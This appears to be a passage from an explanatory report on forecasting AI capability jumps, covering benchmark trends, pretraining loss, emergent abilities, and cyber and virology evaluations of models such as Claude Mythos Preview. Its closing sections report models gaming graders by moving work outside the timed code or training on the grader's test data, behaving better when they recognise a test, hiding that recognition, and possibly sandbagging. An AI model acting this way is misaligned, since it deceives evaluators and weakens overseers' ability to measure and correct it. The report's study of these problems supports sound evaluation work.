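However, the extra points add less information than the same number of independent results would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.6 to 1.7 points of them. Each pair was probably two versions of the same underlying model. The prediction-interval formula is valid only if results scatter independently, and those from two versions of one model don't. If testers count them as separate results, they will calculate too narrow a margin.

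dprkay also tried a different shape, with a jump at Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that it matched the data quite well. On this reading there was both a step and an acceleration, and a single slope ratio mixes them together. A forecaster would expect the next model to be better than the old trend implied but not as good as a doubled rate would make it.

### One company or the whole field?

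METR's estimate also depended on whose models it counted. When METR included all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

A third possibility is that different developers may be speeding up at different times. Epoch AI had earlier found that the best score on the public ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly the time reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), attributes that change almost entirely to OpenAI, which sped up and then overtook everyone else. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI.

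So each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice. If the earlier speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the later one might be Anthropic getting the same benefit about a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much.

A late, one-time benefit is the best rival explanation of the public data. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI partly because of evidence it couldn't publish, so outsiders can't tell how well it answered this objection. Future results would help, because Anthropic should stay on a steady new line if the benefit was one-time, but the line should bend again if AI keeps speeding up research.

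Pooling data from several companies can also make growth appear to speed up when no single company's growth has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd illustrates this with revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, growth in their combined revenue climbed towards tenfold, even if neither company grew any faster than before. A capability series that tracks the leading model could produce a similar false alarm if a company that has always improved quickly takes the lead. Testers can guard against this by keeping a separate series for each developer, though each will contain fewer results.

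### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of series. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Anyone with a suitable set of unseen text can measure the loss of every model, and models don't soon reach a maximum score.

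OpenAI reported losses for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on unseen text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

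Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by this measure there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Yet that period included the arrival of reasoning models and an acceleration in ECI scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public ECI.

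OpenAI had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on development. In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But loss doesn't reflect the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, so models with nearly equal loss can differ widely in AECI. Lorica summarises two of the worries about using loss as a limit: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

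A tester would have missed the progress of 2024 and 2025 by tracking only loss, and could have missed the change in 2026 by tracking only benchmark indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with better pretraining might gain less than expected on benchmarks if it is worse at turning long reasoning into a correct answer.

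The break in loss may also be smaller than a factor of seven suggests. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. If so, the earlier rate was unusually slow, and dividing by it exaggerates the change. Averaged over the period since 2022, the two fitted lines fall by roughly 0.045 a year, so the recent pace is between three and four times the long-run average. Mowshowitz also relays doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, and the set of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

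### Does capability have a unit?

All of these comparisons treat a point on an index as the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, argues that nothing justifies this. Suppose your rival's chance of beating you in a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Under item response theory, these are two equal steps in ability, but the rival may not have learned the same amount of mathematics each time. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 because of the designers' assumptions. Loss is more like reaction time, which is related to intelligence but isn't proportional to it.

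Whether progress seems to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Four models that score 100, 110, 120 and 130 seem to improve steadily. If researchers square the scores, the gains become 2,100, 2,300 and 2,500, so progress seems to speed up. If they take logarithms instead, it seems to slow down. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and all three could fit the same test results if the researchers also adjusted the formula that links ability to success.

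Lewis's argument is a particular problem for a record-breaking model. No earlier Anthropic model had scored above Opus 4.6, so someone could compress the scale above that point until Mythos Preview lay exactly on the old line, without moving any earlier results. Only the difficulty of the benchmarks counts against doing so, and few were hard enough to help. Agreement between two indexes isn't strong confirmation either. Researchers often write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, so Lewis suggests that a shared measurement flaw could make the 2024 acceleration appear in both the ECI and METR's time horizons.

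Jumps still mean something despite this argument. Eight models in a row fitted a straight line on a scale that Anthropic had not designed around Mythos Preview, and the same line predicted Opus 4.7 well, so it had some practical value for forecasting. Rescaling also can't change which model is better, or whether a model has passed a fixed level of ability. Testers can avoid the problem by measuring how many months pass before an ordinary model matches the one that jumped. The answer is the same on any scale, but getting it requires waiting for later models and testing them too.

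## How often have AI systems jumped ahead of expectations?

Past surprises are a more realistic way than formulas to judge how much a record of earlier results helps. For each surprise, it is useful to ask whether testers had a baseline series, whether it made the jump visible, and whether it gave any warning beforehand. A series can make a jump obvious without having warned of it, because a score far outside the earlier range stands out even if nobody expected it.

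### Jumps in other technologies

Nobody has systematically counted surprises in AI. The research group AI Impacts came closest with its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which studied technology in general to learn whether AI progress was likely to be abrupt. The group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for steep graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). It deliberately favoured cases that looked abrupt, and got through 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

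To measure a jump, the researchers estimated how fast a technology had been improving, usually assuming linear or exponential growth. They converted the latest advance into years of progress at that rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. An invention that lifts it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in 5, so it is 95 years ahead. The researchers counted an advance as a jump if it was at least 10 years ahead, and as a "large" jump if it was at least 100 years ahead. Many of the older trends were patchy, so they also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

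They found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, accounted for all 14. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

That figure is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. It is an even poorer guide to AI. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither contained a jump of ten years. But ten years is far too high a threshold for a field that moves this fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Ten years at that rate is about 25 doublings, so a model would have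 to lengthen its tasks roughly 50-million-fold in one step to count. A jump of a few months could upset a developer's safety plans.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that jumps were most common in "product features", which are qualities, such as the size of ships, that people value but that aren't the main point of the product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Exploit writing may have been a similar case for Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model to do it. The analogy is loose, but it gives testers some reason to expect more jumps in narrow dangerous skills than in a broad capability index.

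Some of the historical jumps were predictable. In 1919 two pilots made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Planes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough to make the crossing. Someone who tracked their speed and range could have predicted roughly what would happen once they could cover 1,600 miles, even though past crossing speeds gave no sign of the jump. Grace thinks people could have foreseen the intercontinental missile in much the same way.

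In the roughly one thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nobody could have predicted that jump from even a complete record of earlier explosives, because nuclear weapons used a different source of energy. The warning came from physics, where researchers had recently discovered nuclear fission.

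Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, testers who see one model jump ahead should expect the next few models to improve faster than the old trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

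The best-known argument about surprise in AI began with the language models of the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collected dozens of examples, including simple arithmetic, where the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and accuracy rose abruptly at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities arrived in the same way, a long series of low scores would be no reason to expect a low score from the next, larger model.

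Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness came largely from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in one large collection of tests appeared under just two kinds of score, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough score.

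Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task in 0.8^20 of its attempts, or about 1%. If the next model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed in 36%. Testers who allow ten attempts will probably see no successes from the first model (the chance is 89%) and three or four from the second. If they instead count how many steps each model completes before its first mistake, the averages are about 4 and 12. That is still a big improvement, but the testers would have seen from the first model's score that it could already do part of the task.

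The jump still matters, because an attacker who needs all 20 steps is about 30 times as likely to succeed with the second model. So Wei and colleagues could be right that a usable ability arrived suddenly, even if Schaeffer and colleagues are also right that better scoring would have shown it coming. Wei's team had acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress on long answers. The lesson for testers is to score the parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole, as AISI does with its simulated network attack.

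In a later paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the knowledge they needed, then measured how many simple steps they could carry out in a row. Small gains in accuracy per step again produced large gains in the length of task, but accuracy didn't stay constant as it does in the calculation above. It fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models bigger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks by fixing this problem, while a test of single steps would show almost no change.

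Luck in training can also make progress look sudden. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, nearly every copy either learned the skill or didn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one copy at each size might have seen a sudden leap. Most of these experiments used artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to leading models. If they do, giving partial credit on tests won't remove every surprise, because a company trains its largest model only once.

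The 2026 research on forecasting emergence found warning signs during training, but they came too late to help anyone who tests only finished models. On the whole, the original claim overstated how unpredictable abilities are. But the reply is of little use to a tester who has only a pass-or-fail score and a handful of attempts, and many tests of dangerous abilities have provided only that.

### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

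By April 2026, there were much better records of AI models' hacking ability than there had been of their arithmetic ability in 2022. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had several years of results to compare it with. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network.

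The most careful argument that the reaction was overblown is Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post published about four weeks after the announcement. It points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to finishing The Last Ones, completing 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. The post also fits a trend line to earlier record scores on each public hacking test, estimates how many months ahead of the line Mythos Preview was, and pools the estimates to get a lead of less than a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, did about as well and cost much less to run.

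Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reached a very different figure. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared Mythos with a straight line fitted to results since early 2025.

| Estimate | Mythos Preview, months ahead | GPT-5.5, months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Point Estimate, May 2026 | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) |
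| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

People disagreed partly because they meant different versions of Mythos Preview. Evaluators had tested an early version, saved during development, and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Point Estimate relied on AISI's first round of results. AISI later received a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10.

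The choice of tests mattered as well. Point Estimate considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a big jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend. But CyberGym requires a model to crash a program using one particular flaw, and Epoch AI found that some of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. It suspected that leading models had effectively reached the highest achievable score. If so, the similar scores show only that both models could reach that limit. Harder tests of exploit writing, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared after Mythos Preview and showed a clear gap between the two models.

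Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for the model that Anthropic's partners used, but it is very uncertain. Much of the gain came from four sources: the two new exploit tests, AISI's simulated networks, and a set of financial programs that Anthropic itself had assembled. Point Estimate also raised a fair objection about dates. Trend lines usually place a model at its public release, but Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so they had to place it at its announcement. Other companies also have strong models for weeks or months before selling them, so this makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it would if every company's models were dated the same way. Still, a delay of a month or two wouldn't account for a seven-month lead, and even Point Estimate calculated that the model was five to seven months ahead on Anthropic's own index of general ability.

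### Did AISI's series give a warning?

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, were doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the expected growth in a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. The faster rate didn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each one gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

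The series made the jump visible and gave partial warning that the pace had already picked up. But AISI describes the February figure as an internal estimate, so it could have helped British officials prepare, while companies and researchers elsewhere had little chance to act on it before Mythos Preview arrived.

The series couldn't show how large the jump was. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit on tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

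Later results make it look less likely that the jump was isolated. AISI has built harder simulated networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for all organisations.

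All-or-nothing scoring tends to exaggerate changes like this one, from no successes to success in every completed run. The count of solved runs would be the same whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the beginning or just before the end. The comparison does show that the test wasn't simply too easy. AISI could show this because it ran an older model on the new test, which costs little and immediately gives a new series a second data point.

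### Finding flaws without a baseline

Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding software flaws, which is much harder to check than its claim about exploiting them. Epoch AI found no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so its researchers had to look for real-world evidence.

Those signs seemed striking at first. Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

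But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were searching far harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that many programs use to transfer data, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was notably better than the earlier tools.

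Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview was better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. That seems reasonable, though it is hard for any model to show its ability on a single project that others had already searched thoroughly. A test that gave old and new models the same code and the same budget would have shown whether Mythos Preview was better at searching or had just searched more. Without such a test, nobody can say with confidence whether the ability to find flaws jumped, let alone whether anyone could have foreseen it.

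### The virology forecast

In biology, a relevant test existed before the surprise, but the forecasters hadn't seen its results. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls the survey the largest study of expert views on how language models might help people make biological weapons.

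The researchers asked participants how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, how that risk would change if AI gained each of 13 abilities, and when they expected AI to gain them. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

This ability was defined by performance on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the test with 57 virologists, and it consists of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the 22.1% average of virologists with internet access, and beat 94% of them. For the survey's higher bar, the researchers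 compared AI with the best of five teams of virologists.

The median participant expected AI to reach that bar after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the comparison for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* and found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, only a few months after the survey. The typical forecast was therefore wrong by about five years or more. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

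According to TIME, the forecasters did not know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the forecasting study, had been testing AI systems for this ability. His team published its results in April. A forecaster who had seen even one earlier model's score beside the 22.1% expert average would have had good reason not to answer "after 2030".

The forecasters' error therefore isn't evidence of a jump. They had no published series of scores to extrapolate, so models could have been improving steadily towards the bar while almost everyone assumed they were far below it. Or the arrival of reasoning models, including o3, may have sped up progress. One score from April 2025 can't show which happened. Forecasters are better placed now that Anthropic routinely runs the same test on its models and publishes the scores.

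Taken at face value, the experts' survey estimates implied that the risk of a deadly epidemic was already five times as high as they thought. But the experts had assumed that a model that did well on the test would give an attacker practical help, and later evidence made that look less certain. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave some of 153 novices access to AI models in a real laboratory. Access made no significant difference to how many participants completed a core set of tasks.

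The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked people to predict the results of that trial. Its report, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Experts had earlier underestimated by years how soon AI would do well on a written test. A baseline series of test scores would have corrected that error, but they wouldn't have learned from it how much a high score mattered.

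### Missing tests, unread results or real breaks?

These cases can't show how often AI systems jump ahead of expectations, because people remember them for being surprising, much as AI Impacts chose trends that looked abrupt. They do suggest that surprise is weak evidence of a real break in the trend. In virology, the main problem was a result that forecasters couldn't read. In finding software flaws, the main problem was a missing test, as it was when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without testing for sycophancy. Much of the apparent emergence of abilities in 2022 came from scores that hid partial progress.

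Exploit writing is the clearest exception. Epoch AI's index and AISI's series both put Mythos Preview well above trend, and nobody could have predicted its Firefox results from the earlier ones. GLM-5.3 later made another leap in exploit writing without a new base model. The completed attack on The Last Ones should have been much less surprising, since Opus 4.6 had once come within four steps of completing it.

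These cases need different remedies. Publishing results promptly would have helped most with virology, and could have spread AISI's February warning beyond the government. Measuring how well models find flaws requires a new test with a fixed budget. More routine testing might not have given much more notice of a real jump like the one in exploit writing, but it could have shortened the argument afterwards. Epoch AI published its estimate nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the estimate depended heavily on exploit tests that hadn't existed at the launch. If evaluators had already run equally hard tests on Opus 4.6 and earlier models, they could have measured the jump as soon as they had access to Mythos Preview.

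## When do old and new results stop being comparable?

Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for many of the tests that evaluators had used to track its predecessors. This is the most serious objection to relying on a trend line, because testers may lose comparable results just when they need them. Scores can reach a test's maximum, testers can change the tasks or the scaffold, and models can start to recognise a test or learn its questions in advance. Any of these can move scores off the trend even if the models' real abilities are still following it.

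### Running out of room

Saturation is the state of a test on which leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. It sets in gradually. Under item response theory, the information that one question adds about a model's ability is

*a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *a* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. The product is largest when *p* is 50%. Testers need about 5 times as many questions to measure a model that answers 95% correctly as precisely as one that answers half, and about 25 times as many if it answers 99%.

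Some tests have stayed useful for only months. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the biology test LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Developers could no longer use a low score to argue that the model was safe, though the high score didn't prove that it was dangerous.

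Anthropic's tests of AI research ability went the same way. They were rule-out evaluations, with marks that the company mostly equated to hours of skilled human work. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave these results:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program (kernel) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
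| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second internal suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

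Mythos Preview passed every threshold except the one for the compiler task, so the suite no longer worked as a rule-out test. The company stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1, which didn't distinguish between recent models. Most of the tasks it kept have scores with no maximum, such as speed-ups, so they can still be used to rank models that have all passed the highest threshold.

METR also had trouble measuring new models that spring. In May, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains the entire new interval. METR's time-horizon series therefore couldn't establish that Mythos Preview was better at software than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's exploit tests had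 shown an enormous difference between them.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which restored some of the missing range and let METR tell strong models apart again. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, well beyond the old 16-hour limit. But experts estimated most of the human times in the new set, including most of those for the longest tasks. The old set had the same weakness, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

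The update also includes a few tasks that call for judgement, on which models still have plenty of room to improve. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations, Faisal writes, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Such tasks may stay useful for longer, but people have to grade them, and a few grades are a poor basis for a forecast. Testers can instead write harder tasks with checkable answers, though *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that each generation costs more to build than the last.

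### A different scaffold, a different score

The table lists a 190-fold speed-up for Opus 4.6 on the kernel task, measured with Anthropic's standard scaffold. With an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427-fold. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold one to 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.6 from just under the 8-hour mark to well past the 40-hour mark.

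The choice of scaffold also affects how Mythos Preview compares with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's 399-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold is twice Opus 4.6's result with the same scaffold, but slightly below the 427-fold speed-up Opus 4.6 reached with an experimental one. Only the first comparison is fair. Anthropic gave no experimental result for Opus 4.5 or Mythos Preview, so the 427-fold result is a useful warning about what Opus 4.6 could do but can't be used to show a trend across models. Running every model with both a fixed scaffold and the best one available would give testers a trend line and a better estimate of the danger.

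Even a fixed scaffold may suit some models better than others. In January 2026 METR moved from its own testing software to AISI's, and checked the change by running five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, while the three Claude models showed no significant difference. METR now tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold to suit it. It is reasonable to keep the effort spent on each model roughly constant instead of the software, but effort is harder to measure than a software version is to check.

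Mistakes in testing can also make old and new results hard to compare. Anthropic discovered that its tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million, and had to run Opus 4.6 again. In March, METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, first reported as about 14.5 hours, is now about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR could fix that kind of mistake from saved results, but Anthropic needed access to the model to fix its own.

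Trials with human participants are the hardest to repeat. Anthropic asked biologists to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted the errors that would make it fail. Participants averaged 5.6 of these errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not mean that the newer model was less helpful, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours and the other two groups had three. The samples were also small, with ten people each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is sounder because both groups had the same deadline.

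### When METR changed its tasks

METR also enlarged its task set that January, from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. These were improvements, but they moved old results as well as new ones. METR reported these changes in time horizon:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
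|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4, or about four doublings. On the new tasks it was 59 times, or nearly six doublings. Comparing the GPT-4 figure from the old set with the GPT-5 figure from the new one would give 25 times, which is wrong for either set.

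METR tried to find out which change was responsible. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software and got almost identical horizons (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for instance), so most of the difference came from the tasks and from chance. The new estimates generally fell inside the old confidence intervals, but this is only partly reassuring for a tester, because the estimated doubling time since 2023 still shortened from 165 days to 131.

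### Leaked questions and new ways to cheat

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 problems without having seen the answers, but its training data contained the answers to 20 of the 100. It will score about 60. A constant error would do little harm to a trend line, but questions spread online after a test is published, so later models tend to gain more from contamination than earlier ones. This makes progress look faster than it is, and one badly contaminated model can look like a sudden improvement.

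Models also find ways to score well without doing the task. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview using two tricks that Anthropic had never seen in its research tests. On the language-model training task, the model moved the real work outside the timed part of the program. On the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the flagged attempts and had people check the best remaining ones. According to Metavert, reviewers of METR's tasks of more than eight hours judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

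If testers remove false successes from the newest results but nobody reviewed the older results as strictly, progress looks slower than it was. Testers who keep full transcripts can go back and apply the same standard to both.

### Models that recognise a test

Several groups have used different methods to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* gives a detection rate of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the slightly older Opus 4.1. A summary called *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined activity inside Mythos Preview's network and found that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. The Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview figures come from different tests and different ways of counting, so they don't show that awareness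 halved between the two models.

Testers also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it suspects a test. Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a change in how the model reasons about tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally trained on the written reasoning of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to leave suspicious thoughts out. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, showed significant rates of test awareness, which was "not always verbalized". It also found that the model's awareness of being graded rose during training and was lower in ordinary use.

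The risk to comparisons over time is clearest in tests of behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of testing Opus 4.6. Apollo Research saw no egregious misconduct in early tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further work. When Anthropic suppressed one internal signal linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved moderately more often, and more often than Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 normally did. The comparison with those two models is imperfect because they were unaltered, and changing a network's internal activity can have side effects. Still, the result suggests that newer models could appear to behave better than older ones partly because they are better at spotting tests.

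Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested may matter less for tests of ability. Developers train models to score well, and a model that knows it is being graded may try harder. The worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, for instance to avoid restrictions on its use. A baseline series gives some protection, because a model that holds back a lot will fall below the trend. But results often dip for other reasons. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the six research tasks, and a new scaffold reversed the deficit on one of them. A dip is therefore a reason to investigate, not evidence of sandbagging. A model could also escape notice by holding back just enough to land on the trend line.

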